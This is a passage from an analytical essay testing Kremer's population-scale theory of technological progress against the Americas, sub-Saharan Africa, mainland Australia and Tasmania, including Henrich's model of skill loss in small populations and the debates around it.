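| Eurasia (with North Africa) | 4.0 | 11.0 | 22 |
| The Americas | 0.2 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2 | 3.9 | 8 |

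One objection is that "domesticable" may only mean that somebody domesticated the animal. If Native Americans had tamed the bison, it would be on the list. Diamond replies that breeders have added no valuable large species in recent times, even with modern science. That suggests that most of the remaining animals really are unsuitable, although people today also need a new farm animal much less than people did 8,000 years ago.

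The wheel is a good test of whether the Americas lacked ideas or animals. People on Mexico's Gulf coast made clay toys with working wheels and axles, so somebody had the idea. But Mexico had no animal that could pull a cart, and llamas never spread there from the Andes. More inventors would probably not have made much difference to this. (A wheelbarrow needs no animal, so the lack of animals is not a complete explanation either.)

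Some of these biological advantages are rival explanations to population size, while others worked by increasing it. Oxen and horses supplied power and transport directly, whatever the number of inventors. Crops worked mainly by feeding people. Diamond estimates that farmers and herders typically live 10 to 100 times as densely as hunter-gatherers, and he argues that their surplus food supported metalworkers and scribes who grew none of their own. In Kremer's terms, better crops are like better land, which raises the population and so the number of inventors. Diamond's account of why Eurasia had so many people is therefore compatible with Kremer's account of what those people did. The two accounts disagree only about whether extra people would have helped if the plants and animals had been the same.

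The Americas had so few large animals because most had died out at the end of the last ice age, around the time people arrived. Riahi estimates that the Americas lost 49 percent of their large mammal species, Eurasia 32 percent and sub-Saharan Africa 2 percent. He argues that African animals survived because they had evolved alongside human hunters, while American animals had never met any. In his theory, moderate losses were best for farming because they pushed people to manage herds and left animals that could adapt to being managed. In Africa, where game stayed plentiful, people had little reason to manage herds.

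The pattern of losses fits his theory of extinction well. The date when people first reached a region explains 78 percent of the variation in losses across 128 countries, and the result holds after he allows for climate and terrain. However, the countries fall into a handful of regions that people settled at different times, so they provide far fewer than 128 independent tests. The link to domestication is weaker. Northern Eurasia also lost 49 percent of its large mammals, yet its countries average 3.8 domesticable species, almost twenty times the American figure. The share of species lost therefore cannot explain which regions kept domesticable ones.

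Still, the extinctions matter for Kremer's comparison. The Americas had lost most of their large animals before anyone farmed there, so slower invention cannot have caused this disadvantage.

### Did Eurasia's shape help ideas to spread?

Diamond also argued that crops and animals could spread a long way across Eurasia without meeting a different climate or day length, because it is wide from east to west. The Americas run north to south, so maize from Mexico had to adapt to North America's short summers and different day lengths. It reached the southern United States only around 2000 BC, at least 3,000 years after people first domesticated it. Farmers whose crops came from southwest Asia had settled much of Europe and reached the English Channel by about 5000 BC, some 3,000 years after wheat was first domesticated.

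The axis hypothesis refines the scale argument more than it competes with it, because it concerns effective population. If techniques spread poorly between Mexico and the Andes, each region had its own pool of inventors. Koch and colleagues' review suggests that roughly 20 million people lived in each.

Tests of the hypothesis have given mixed results. The Brown Daily Herald's *Research bolsters migration theory* (2011) reports that the geneticists Sohini Ramachandran and Noah Rosenberg found good evidence for it. Other researchers found that historical states tended to stretch from east to west and that languages vary more from north to south. These results show that people and cultures spread more easily along lines of latitude, but they don't show that Eurasia as a whole was easier to cross.

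Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, tested both parts of the claim. They paired each of 1,094 traditional mainland societies with its nearest neighbours and checked whether the two shared traits such as house type, main crop or rules of inheritance. Pairs separated by large differences in temperature or rainfall generally shared fewer traits, as Diamond would expect, though difficulty of travel mattered more. They then measured the barriers around 16 places where farming began. Eurasian places did not have consistently lower barriers than the others, either in today's climate or in reconstructed climates of 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago.

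This is the most direct test so far, and it makes a general Eurasian advantage doubtful. But its climate measures leave out day length, one of the two things that Diamond says held maize back. The test also averages the barriers between each place and a hundred neighbours, although a crop needs only one good route. The Himalayas and the Arabian desert make Eurasia look difficult to cross on average, but wheat still reached both Europe and India.

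### The problem of sub-Saharan Africa

Kremer counts sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World because there was some contact across the Sahara. That contact brought only some of Eurasia's inventions south. Cattle, sheep and goats spread from the north, though slowly, because they met new diseases and climates. Wheat and barley could not grow in the summer-rain regions beyond Ethiopia, so farmers there had to wait for local crops such as sorghum and millet.

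In *Population and Technology*, a preliminary draft, the economist Birchenall (2007) proposes comparing sub-Saharan Africa with the Americas instead. The two are more like each other than like Eurasia, since both cross the equator, run north to south and have few large-seeded grasses or animals suitable for domestication. He argues that Africa had more people but developed less. Before farming, Africans were the most genetically diverse people in the world, which suggests a large population, yet farming came late to Africa. One set of estimates gives sub-Saharan Africa 78 million people in 1500 and the Americas 42 million. But in AD 800 the Americas had ten cities of more than 20,000 people and sub-Saharan Africa had five.

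Several parts of this argument are weak. Genetic diversity also builds up with time, so it may show that African populations were old rather than large, as Birchenall acknowledges. If the Americas had about 60 million people, Africa's lead in population in 1500 is uncertain, and it disappears on McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 38 million for sub-Saharan Africa. Africa had more cities of that size than the Americas by 1500, 24 against 17, though Birchenall attributes two thirds of the African ones to Muslim or other outside influence. Many Africans also worked iron, which nobody in the Americas did, and Africans may have invented ironworking independently.

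Newer dates for the start of farming, though, support him. Birchenall puts it at 4,750 years ago in Mexico, only slightly earlier than in Africa. The UNESCO chapter dates Mexican squash to about 10,000 years ago and African sorghum to about 4,000. On these dates, people in Africa, the continent with the longest human history, began growing crops thousands of years after people in the Americas, who were the most recent arrivals. If Africa had a large early population, it did not lead to early farming there.

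Treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region also changes the main comparison. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, it had about 1.5 people per square kilometre in 1500, almost exactly the density of the Americas if they had 60 million people. The rest of the Old World had about 6.3, four times as many. So two regions with few domesticable animals had similar densities, although one had some contact with Eurasia and the other had none, as Diamond's account would predict. Kremer's account also fits, because both regions are smaller than Eurasia.

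The Old World had more land, people and useful species than the Americas. People in both hemispheres invented many of the same things in roughly the same order, but those in the Old World did so sooner. With only two cases to compare, we cannot tell how much of this lead came from having more inventors rather than from the other advantages.

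## Mainland Australia

Kremer used land area as a stand-in for the number of potential inventors. Australia has a fifth of the area of the Americas, but as Kremer noted, more than half of it is desert with less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, so it is a hard test of this stand-in.

In *Calories and Bytes*, the archaeologist Rhys Jones (1978) described Joseph Birdsell's finding that inland Aboriginal tribes held larger territories where less rain fell. Tribes averaged 400 to 500 people, so population density roughly followed plant growth "and not technology", as Jones put it. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication*, a paper that draws on Aboriginal people's relations with dingoes, reports that coastal groups lived up to 100 times as densely as desert groups. On Kremer's conversion from density to technology, those coastal groups would have had technology 4.6 times as good as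 that of the desert groups. Their tools differed far less than that, so population density within Australia mostly reflects differences in the land.

### How many people lived there in 1788

Kremer acknowledged that his figure of 0.2 million was at the low end. For decades most scholars relied on an estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 people, which the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown made in 1930 from the records of explorers and officials. Dockrill (2026) points out in *Australia's Indigenous Population Was 7 Times Larger Than Estimated, Study Finds* that he meant this as a minimum.

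Most of those records date from after the first epidemics. Smallpox broke out near Sydney in 1789, a year after British settlers landed, and a modelling study described in Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* estimates that it killed about 220,000 people. That is more than Kremer's population figure for the whole continent. But the same research team argues for a large population, and a model that assumes more people will usually produce more deaths, so the estimate is not independent evidence that the population was large.

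Later researchers tried other methods. In 1987 the archaeologists Peter White and John Mulvaney raised the estimate to 750,000. Excavations had shown that people in Tasmania and western Victoria used the land more intensively than the written records suggested, according to *Archaeologists and the knowledge frontier*, from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive. *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* (Williams, Ulm and colleagues, 2015) used growth rates based on radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more charcoal behind. Starting from an assumed 2,000 to 3,000 first settlers 50,000 years ago, this method gives a population of 1.16 million in the last 500 years. A simulation of the continent's first settlement, described in the University of Queensland's *Rapid peopling of Australia and New Guinea by large Indigenous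 population*, estimated that Australia's population could have reached 3 million.

The newest estimate, from a team led by Alan Williams, combines two computer models, two genetic reconstructions and the radiocarbon record. Its median is 2.22 million people. The team considers 2 to 3 million most likely and more than 5 million possible.

| Estimate | Population (million) | People per km² | American density divided by Australian | Old World density divided by Australian |
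|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 0.2 | 0.026 | 60 | 186 |
| Radcliffe-Brown, upper figure | 0.3 | 0.039 | 40 | 124 |
| White and Mulvaney | 0.75 | 0.098 | 16 | 50 |
| Radiocarbon growth rates | 1.16 | 0.15 | 10 | 32 |
| Five methods combined | 2.22 | 0.29 | 5 | 17 |
| Settlement simulation | 3 | 0.39 | 4 | 12 |

(The American density assumes 60.5 million people, the estimate by Koch and colleagues.)

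None of the newer methods is very reliable. Doubling the assumed number of first settlers doubles the radiocarbon estimate, and the simulation estimates how many people the land could feed, which may differ from how many lived there. But the low figures are based on records of a population that disease and violence had already reduced, so a total above 1 million seems more likely than Kremer's estimate.

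### What the higher figures do to Kremer's model

Australia stays in third place on every estimate. It also moves clearly ahead of Tasmania, where Jones counted about 80 bands of 50 people, or 0.06 people per square kilometre. (The Tasmanian figure also comes from colonial records and may be too low as well.)

However, a population of 2.2 million means that Australia's density rose ninefold from the assumed starting value. Kremer's simplest model predicted that density would hardly change, so this prediction no longer counts as one of the model's successes.

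The slower-diverging versions of the research equation, which fit a population of 60.5 million in the Americas, do surprisingly well. Applying them to Australia, without using any Australian data except its area, gives these predictions:

| λ | φ | Predicted Australian population (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.3 |

All three combinations predict a final population close to the new estimate, but only because they assume that Australia began with a share of the world's people proportional to its land, or about 236,000. Williams and Ulm's study estimates that only 36,000 people lived there between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, so the assumption overstates the initial number of inventors more than sixfold. If poor land explains the shortfall, the same combinations predict a final population of only 60,000 to 120,000.

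The radiocarbon series instead shows the population growing 32-fold. Invention might explain some of this growth, but the climate may also have kept the population of 10,000 BC far below the number that existing tools could support.

### What changed after the seas rose

At the end of the ice age, people lived in about half of the continent, mostly in places where they had survived the worst of the cold and drought. Between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago the climate became warmer and wetter, and they spread across about three quarters of the continent, including much of the desert. Small stone blades with one blunted edge spread widely in this period, along with a style of rock art and the language family that later covered most of Australia. Then El Niño droughts became common, and between about 4,500 and 2,000 years ago people abandoned marginal areas and the area they used shrank by about a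 quarter.

Many practices that Europeans later recorded became common in the past 2,000 years. People ate a wider range of foods, ground more seeds, traded over long distances and gathered in large numbers for ceremonies. They also stayed longer in one place. About 29 percent of the sites from this period have more than one radiocarbon date within a 500-year span, twice the share in any earlier period.

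Some of the technology required a lot of work. In southwestern Victoria, the Gunditjmara people cut channels through volcanic rock and built stone walls to trap eels. The oldest dated channel is about 6,600 years old, and people were still adding walls within the last thousand years. In Arnhem Land, on the north coast, Jones found that fish traps combined high yield and reliability better than any other way of getting food. Spear-throwers, which lengthen the arm and so increase a spear's speed, are harder to date because wood rarely survives. People in some regions still threw spears by hand, according to the magazine Quillette (2025).

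Technology did change, and population growth sped up as the population became larger. The growth rate calculated from the radiocarbon series was about 0.006 percent a year around 7,000 years ago and about 0.1 percent a year between 2,250 and 1,250 years ago. Although this pattern resembles Kremer's feedback, the changes in growth coincide with changes in climate. Williams and colleagues attribute the late boom to wetter conditions, which let people make more use of techniques they already had. Growth then fell to about 0.01 percent a year when the population was at its largest.

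Genetic evidence makes the population growth less certain. *Indigenous Australian genomes show deep structure and rich novel variation* infers from shared stretches of DNA that the number of people having children in several communities was small and stable for most of the past 6,000 years, while Eurasian populations grew steadily. The continent's total population could still have grown if people formed more communities of the same size, but this is only a possibility.

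### Did Aboriginal people farm?

In *Dark Emu* (2014), the writer Bruce Pascoe argued that many Aboriginal people were farmers who sowed, irrigated and harvested crops and lived in settled villages. He thought colonists ignored this because it weakened their claim to the land. He drew largely on the journals of early explorers and settlers, who described miles of cut grass stacked in heaps along the Darling River, stores of grain, dams, wells and substantial houses.

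The anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe replied in *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021). They accepted that people used fire to manage the land, harvested and stored seeds, replanted the tops of yams and built elaborate traps. But they argued that Pascoe had quoted his sources selectively and treated rare practices as general ones. Elders who had grown up living off the land had described their methods to anthropologists in detail, and regular sowing was not among them. Many Aboriginal people held ceremonies to keep plants and animals plentiful. Sutton and Walshe thought that calling them farmers treated farming as the superior way of life and undervalued foragers' knowledge.

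There is good evidence of substantial settlements. *Reimagining the relationship between Gondwanan forests and Aboriginal land management* quotes a gold prospector in Queensland's wet tropics who reported in 1876 that he had counted eleven "townships" of well-thatched huts. It also describes finds of thousands of stone axes and grinding stones. There were stone villages at Lake Condah in Victoria and on High Cliffy Island in the northwest. But people can live in villages without farming if wild food is plentiful enough, as it was around the eel traps.

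Sutton and Walshe have the stronger case about sowing on the mainland. Fields that people sowed for generations should have left domesticated grains, which have shapes that wild grains lack, and nobody has found any. Whether Aboriginal Australians farmed matters less for the scale argument than for the public dispute. If managing wild plants and eels produced more food per square kilometre, it was technological progress whether or not it was farming, and Kremer's description of Australians as hunters and gatherers leaves that progress out. Managing wild foods still fed far fewer people per square kilometre than farming did in Mexico or China.

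### Contact across the Torres Strait

Australia was less isolated than the scale argument requires. People in the New Guinea highlands were growing bananas, taro and yams by about 7,000 years ago, perhaps earlier. By then the sea had covered the land that joined New Guinea to Australia, but the Torres Strait is only about 150 kilometres wide and full of islands.

Farming spread at least halfway across the Torres Strait. In *Multidisciplinary evidence for early banana (Musa cvs.) cultivation on Mabuyag Island*, Robert Williams, Wright and colleagues found traces of bananas planted on the island about 2,000 years ago, and of terraces and intensive cultivation from about 1,300 years ago. The practice most likely came from New Guinea. In ANU's *Indigenous banana cultivation dates back over 2,000 years*, Williams rejects the old view that the strait divided farmers from foragers. Islanders also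 traded with people on Cape York, the mainland's northern tip, who adopted their outrigger canoes and drums but not the bow and arrow, or gardening as a way of life.

Diamond gives three reasons why Australians remained foragers: a lack of suitable species, a small population on dry land, and isolation. He says that only one native plant, the macadamia nut, has proved suitable for domestication. This is less convincing in the far north, where some suitable plants grew wild. Jones listed yams, a wild rice and possibly taro among the plants of Arnhem Land, and the wild rice belongs to the species from which Asian farmers bred their crop. Some people in northern Australia also had neighbours who gardened.

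They may have had little to gain from gardening. Jones and his colleague Betty Meehan recorded the work of the An-barra people of Arnhem Land for a year. Women gathering shellfish, yams or the seeds of palm-like cycads obtained 1,000 to 1,400 kilocalories an hour, so two hours' work fed one person for a day. One stand of cycads could have fed about 5,000 people. To be worth the effort of clearing and tending it through a long dry season, a garden would have had to produce more food per hour of work than gathering did. The An-barra were buying flour and sugar by the 1970s, so the study is an imperfect guide to earlier life. Jones thought women had worked harder before they could buy food.

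Crops also tend to travel with farmers. *Earliest Pottery on New Guinea Mainland Reveals Austronesian Influences in Highland Environments* describes how, from about 3,000 years ago, settlers carried New Guinea's bananas, taro and yams across much wider seas to uninhabited Pacific islands. Northern Australia already had people, and no large group of farmers moved in, so gardening could spread there only if foragers chose to adopt it.

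Aboriginal people did adopt other things from abroad. Seafarers brought the dingo from Asia more than 3,000 years ago, and it spread across the mainland, where people used it for hunting, warmth and company. Dingoes could also spread on their own, unlike gardening, which requires someone with the skill. The oldest of the small blunted blades predate the dingo by thousands of years, although archaeologists once thought newcomers had brought both. From about 1700, or somewhat earlier, fishers from Makassar in Indonesia visited the north coast every year to collect sea cucumbers, and Aboriginal people adopted their dugout canoes and iron. These visits probably began too late to affect the ranking in 1500.

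In the research equation, an idea becomes part of a region's technology as soon as somebody invents it, but the Torres Strait shows that people can know about a technique for centuries without adopting it. Australians might have had just as little use for gardening if they had invented it themselves, so the absence of farming is weak evidence that they had too few inventors.

New Guinea also doesn't fit a comparison based on land area. It has about a tenth of Australia's area, and Kremer left it out of his comparison, yet its people began farming independently and very early. Their early farming is less surprising if we compare populations instead of land areas. The simulation that gave 3 million people in Australia gave 6.5 million for the single landmass that Australia and New Guinea once formed. Some of the other 3.5 million may have lived on land now under the sea, but New Guinea could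 plausibly have supported as many foragers as Australia. Equal numbers would not explain why only New Guineans became farmers, but their wetter land and better crops might.

Australia is therefore clearer evidence for an effect of land quality than for an effect of population size. Poor land limited the number of inventors, which may well have slowed invention, but dry land and adequate wild food can explain most of the Australian record without that effect.

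## Tasmania

Europeans recorded a far larger gap in technology between Tasmania and mainland Australia than the 3 percent that Kremer's simplest model predicts. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, the Palawa, made about two dozen kinds of object, while people across Bass Strait made nearly all of these and hundreds more. The research equation cannot explain how a people could end up with fewer tools than their ancestors, because it only allows technology to improve.

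In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that Tasmanians lost difficult skills because isolation left too few people to learn from one another. His paper made Tasmania the standard example of a small population losing technology, but there is little archaeological evidence for most of the losses.

### The island and its people

People walked to Tasmania at least 40,000 years ago. The sea closed the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The strait was about 60 kilometres wide at first. Over roughly the next 6,000 years it widened to about 200 kilometres, and the land on the Tasmanian side shrank from 115,000 square kilometres to 68,000. The first recorded visitor after that was the Dutch captain Abel Tasman, in 1642. British colonists arrived in 1803.

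Estimates of the population before colonisation range from about 1,000 to 20,000, and they have shifted with the politics of the time. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, report that two colonists put it at about 7,000 in 1815. The estimates fell sharply after the colonial government exiled most of the survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s. In 1843 a visiting Quaker, James Backhouse, thought there had never been more than 1,000 people. Such low figures can make it seem that colonisation merely hastened a decline already under way. More careful work began in the 1970s with Jones's count of bands, which gave about 4,000 people. N. J. B. Plomley made a similar count and reached almost the same total.

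Byard and Maxwell-Stewart instead worked backwards from January 1831, when at least 311 Palawa were alive. They estimated what share of the original population these survivors represented, allowing for violence, lost hunting grounds, venereal disease that lowered the birth rate, and outbreaks of lung disease that killed an average of 27 percent of the people exposed. Their three models use different assumptions about how much severe scabies there was between 1816 and 1826.

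| People with severe scabies | Share of the population surviving | Original population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 3,850 to 4,600 |
| 2.5% | 4.6% | 6,800 to 8,100 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 10,100 to 12,100 |

(The upper figures assume 20 percent more survivors than the records name.)

Byard and Maxwell-Stewart think the original population was probably larger than 4,000, and their middle model is close to the historian Lyndall Ryan's estimate of 7,000. One of their reasons is that settlers killed about 800 Palawa, which would be at least half of the losses from war and dispossession in the lowest model. In other wars, direct violence has usually caused only about a quarter of the deaths. This argument is reasonable, but the figure of 800 is an estimate based on four Palawa deaths for each settler killed. A difference of five percentage points in the share who survived also nearly triples the models'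 population estimate. A range of 4,000 to 8,000 seems safest. With 7,000 people, Tasmania would have had about 0.10 people per square kilometre, still well below the mainland's density if 2.2 million people lived on the mainland.

The Palawa survived colonisation, and Tasmania has an Aboriginal community today. In 1831 at least 15 Palawa women were living on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, and at least 10 more with sealers in Bass Strait. Several of these women had children, and other people of Palawa descent lived in settlers' households. Ernest Westlake interviewed descendants of Aboriginal women between 1908 and 1910, and QVMAG's *Westlake papers* preserve his notes.

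### What Tasmanians made and what they lost

Men hunted with one-piece wooden spears and throwing clubs. Women dived for abalone and lobsters in very cold water and climbed trees with ropes to catch possums. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Diamond, 1993) also lists stone scrapers, digging sticks, woven baskets, kelp water buckets, skin pouches, shell necklaces and thatched huts. People made canoe-shaped rafts from bundles of bark or rushes for short sea crossings. They also burned the land regularly to keep it open for the animals they hunted, and the resulting grasslands later attracted British sheep farmers.

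Much of this record comes from the journals of George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among the Palawa from 1829 to 1834 and persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The Palawa had already lived through years of war and disease, and people in flight may not have made or carried everything they knew how to make.

Mainlanders had many things that Tasmanians did not, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets, stone axes with handles and sewn bark canoes. But a missing item is a loss only if people in Tasmania had it before the sea rose. Henrich writes that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" these things.

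| Item | Evidence | Did Tasmanians lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Present at least 18,000 years ago, absent after about 3,500 years ago | Yes |
| Fishing | Fish bones common until 5,000 years ago, absent after 3,800 years ago | Disputed |
| Warm sewn clothing | Wear marks on ice-age bone tools | Possibly |
| Fire-making | Doubtful colonial reports | Probably not |
| Boomerangs | Oldest mainland find is 10,000 years old | Unknown |
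| Nets and spear-throwers | Wood and fibre rarely survive | Unknown |
| Dingoes | Reached the mainland after the sea rose | No, they never had them |
| Small blunted blades | Spread on the mainland after the sea rose | No, they probably never had them |

Bone tools are the clearest case. At Rocky Cape, on the northwest coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old, and none in layers younger than about 3,500 years. No colonial observer mentions bone tools either.

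The loss of fishing is less certain. Jones estimated that between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago fish supplied about a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate. By the time Europeans arrived, people on the coast refused fish with disgust. Everett Bassett has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, since the sizes and species fit what seals eat. Henrich objects that people went on butchering seals long after the fish bones disappeared. Even if Tasmanians once fished, they may have stopped by choice. Some archaeologists argue that seals and young seabirds were better food in a cold climate because they contain more fat. Diamond is unconvinced, because Tasmanians went on eating shellfish, which are as lean as fish.

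To keep warm, Tasmanians draped wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bodies. Across the strait, people wore cloaks of possum skins sewn together. Wear marks suggest that ice-age Tasmanians used some of their bone tools to make clothes, so they may have stopped making warmer clothes when they stopped making bone tools. But nobody has found any ice-age clothes there, and they may have been simple too.

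The claim that Tasmanians could not make fire is the weakest. Diamond reported in 1993 that most archaeologists suspected this was true, because Tasmanians carried burning sticks and relit them from a neighbour's fire if they went out. But even people who can start a fire have good reason to carry a lit stick in a wet climate. In 2002 Beth Gott re-examined the evidence in a paper subtitled "Absence of Evidence is Not Evidence", and Henrich accepts that at least some groups could probably make fire when Europeans arrived.

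Tasmanians also made progress while isolated. Their stone tools became smaller and finer, and they brought better stone from further away. About 4,000 years ago they began visiting islands several kilometres offshore to hunt seals and seabirds, which suggests they had invented their canoe-rafts by then. They also moved into parts of the island where nobody had been living. According to a review of the archaeological record summarised in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanian technology as a whole did not become simpler, because people gave up simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

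In 1977 Jones asked whether isolation had condemned Tasmanians to a "slow strangulation of the mind". Other archaeologists were angry, with good reason. His evidence was that people had stopped making one class of tool and had probably stopped eating one kind of food. European writers had been calling Tasmanians primitive for more than a century on evidence no better than this.

### How a small population could lose a skill

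Henrich's model assumes that Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else. It follows one skill at a time, such as making fishhooks, through a cycle that repeats every generation:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation.
2. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.
3. The best of the new generation becomes the one whom the next generation copies.

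*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) gives the example of a master archer who scores 150 on a test and trains a class of novices. The novices' most common score is 30, with a spread of 20. In a class of 1,000, the best student should score about 180 on average, so the next class has a better teacher. In a class of 10, the best student should score only about 88. If that student teaches the next class of 10, its best student should score about 25.

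The general formula is:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here a is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among learners, b is the spread of the results, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm of N, written ln N, rises by about 0.7 whenever N doubles. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the highest values in repeated samples. Copying errors lower the average by a, while having more learners raises it by making an exceptionally good copy more likely. A wider spread also raises the average, because it produces more results far above the most common one.

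The two effects balance, and skill stays constant, when N equals e^(a/b − 0.577). The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on.

| a/b | Learners needed to keep the skill | Chance that one copy beats the original |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | 1 in 400 |
| 7 | 620 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 1 in 22,000 |

Henrich started from Jones's estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He excluded children and assumed that only men or only women practised a given craft, which left about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people unlikely to take up anything new. A pool of 1,000 can keep skills with a ratio up to about 7.5. An island population of 7,000 would raise that limit only to about 8, so the dispute over the Palawa population matters little to the model.

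Simple skills can therefore keep improving while difficult ones decay. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a tutorial that rebuilds the model as a computer simulation, compares an easier skill, with a ratio of 7, and a harder one, with a ratio of 9. With 5,000 learners, both improve. With 1,000, the easier skill still improves but the harder one gets worse every generation. This would fit the finer stone tools that Tasmanians made after the sea rose, if stone-working was easier to learn than the crafts they lost.

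The model also explains why a lost skill might not come back. Even if someone reinvents the fishhook, the next generation's best copy will probably be worse, and the skill fades again. Henrich prefers this to the explanation that a craft disappears by chance, when the few people who know it die without passing it on. Chance would affect easy and difficult crafts alike, and people would eventually reinvent some of the useful ones.

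The size of the effect depends on how much contact Tasmanians had with the mainland before the sea rose. The flooding roughly halved their land. If it only halved the number of learners, from 2,000 to 1,000, then only skills with ratios between about 7.5 and 8.2 would switch from improving to decaying. If Tasmanians had belonged to a pool of 10,000 learners that included mainlanders, the range would extend to 9.8. Henrich hoped experiments would measure a and b for real crafts. Until someone does, the model shows that losses were possible but cannot predict which tools Tasmanians would have lost.

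### Were the simpler tools good enough?

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that Tasmanians had tools sufficient for what they needed to do. Learning a difficult skill takes time, and may not be worth it if people can get food another way. On this view, people gave up tools when they changed how they got their food. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (Read and Andersson, 2020) relates tools to risk. Foragers who would starve if a hunt failed have good reason to make elaborate equipment, while those who can move elsewhere can manage with simpler tools and have less to carry.

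Henrich had tried to answer arguments of this kind in his first paper by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The people there also hunted seals, birds and land animals in a cold, windy climate. But they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes, moccasins and bark canoes with paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

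This comparison shows that such tools can be useful on a cold coast. But Tierra del Fuego is about ten degrees of latitude further south, and if life there was riskier, Read's theory also predicts more complex equipment. The mainland coast facing Tasmania is a fairer comparison. Read suggested that small differences in climate might explain why people there had more complex tools, but Henrich points out that Read did not identify those differences.

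Henrich then tested the role of climate with figures for a range of foraging peoples. He scored each people by taking the most complex tool in each of four categories of food-getting equipment, such as weapons and traps, and adding up their parts. A measure of temperature explained half of the variation in scores. Based on its climate, Tasmania should have scored about 27, but it scored 7. Read's analysis had made Tasmania look less unusual, partly because he replaced its temperature value of 12.6 with 19.1. Henrich objected that Read changed this value for no other people, and that a value of 19.1 would make Tasmania a tropical island.

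Henrich was right about that, and his result makes temperature a poor explanation, but it does not establish that population was the cause. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, also scored far below the prediction, which fits his theory. The Andaman Islanders scored above it. He attributes this to possible contact with Asia, though he admits the evidence for that is slight. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that most later tests on foraging peoples have failed to find an effect of population.

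Read's argument also has a gap, because people can't judge whether learning to make a boomerang is worth the effort if nobody around them makes one. Henrich adds that if each generation had tried bone tools and given up, archaeologists should have found many clumsy or unfinished ones in the later layers, and they have not. But people could also have stopped gradually by copying successful neighbours who didn't use bone tools. Henrich accepts that imitation can spread good decisions in this way, so his theory and Read's are partly compatible.

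### Does everyone copy the best person?

Read also objected that nobody on an island of 68,000 square kilometres could find and copy its single best toolmaker. Henrich replied that assuming they could works against his conclusion, because if people can copy only the best person nearby, the pool of learners is smaller and skills decay more easily. He also considered learners who sometimes copy a parent instead. In his version, this slows change but doesn't change the threshold.

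The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it creates another problem. If people learned only from nearby groups, mainlanders also had few people to learn from, and the rising sea would have made little difference to Tasmanians. Henrich acknowledges that his explanation for the difference between Tasmania and the mainland requires ideas to have travelled widely. There is some evidence that they did within Tasmania. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island after Europeans introduced the animals, and people along the western and northern coasts used a fine stone from a single quarry. But this evidence comes from long after the separation, so it cannot show how well connected people were when the land bridge was open. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also notes that other researchers found a much weaker effect of population when they made some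 of the model's assumptions more realistic.

Read and Andersson's strongest objection is that halving a population from 8,000 to 4,000 makes little difference unless copying the skill well takes someone of a kind found only once in several thousand people, which they compare with an IQ of at least 155. Making a simple bone point does not take a genius, and even a group of 500 should include about ten people in the top 2 percent.

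The comparison with IQ is loose, because Henrich's model concerns the results of copying, which also depend on luck. But the condition is just as strict in his own terms. A skill decays among 1,000 learners only if fewer than one copy in about 1,800 is better than the original. Henrich thinks this is plausible for complex skills, and says that a lower ratio would be enough if learners could not always find the best person. Improvements may be that rare for fine needles or barbed points, but this is hard to believe of every bone tool. Tasmanians stopped making all of them, so the model explains the best-documented loss poorly.

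The effect of population size in models of this kind depends partly on how complexity is defined. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, replaced the usual measure with a definition from the economist Herbert Simon, population size mattered much less. They add that it is impossible to tell from the available evidence which definition is right.

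### Did a warmer climate end the need for bone tools?

Read and Andersson offer a simpler explanation for the loss of bone tools. Ice-age Tasmanians used bone points to make warm clothes, and when the climate warmed they no longer needed either. They add that Tasmanians never stopped making clothing altogether, since early visitors saw people, especially women, wearing simple cloaks on cold days.

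The timing is a problem for this account. Read and Andersson date the disappearance of bone points to about 8,000 years ago, near the end of the warming, but people at Rocky Cape were still making bone tools 4,000 years ago. The two dates could refer to different kinds of tool, and the points used for sewing may have disappeared first. Even then, warming at the end of the ice age does not readily explain why people gave up the remaining bone tools thousands of years later. Nor does it explain why people just across the strait kept their sewn cloaks.

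The slow decline at Rocky Cape fits Henrich's model better, because a skill that is too hard for a small population to maintain should fade over many generations. The decline would also fit a gradual change in how people got their food. Archaeologists have little chance of telling these explanations apart with only one well-documented loss on one island.

### Losing techniques and inventing them faster

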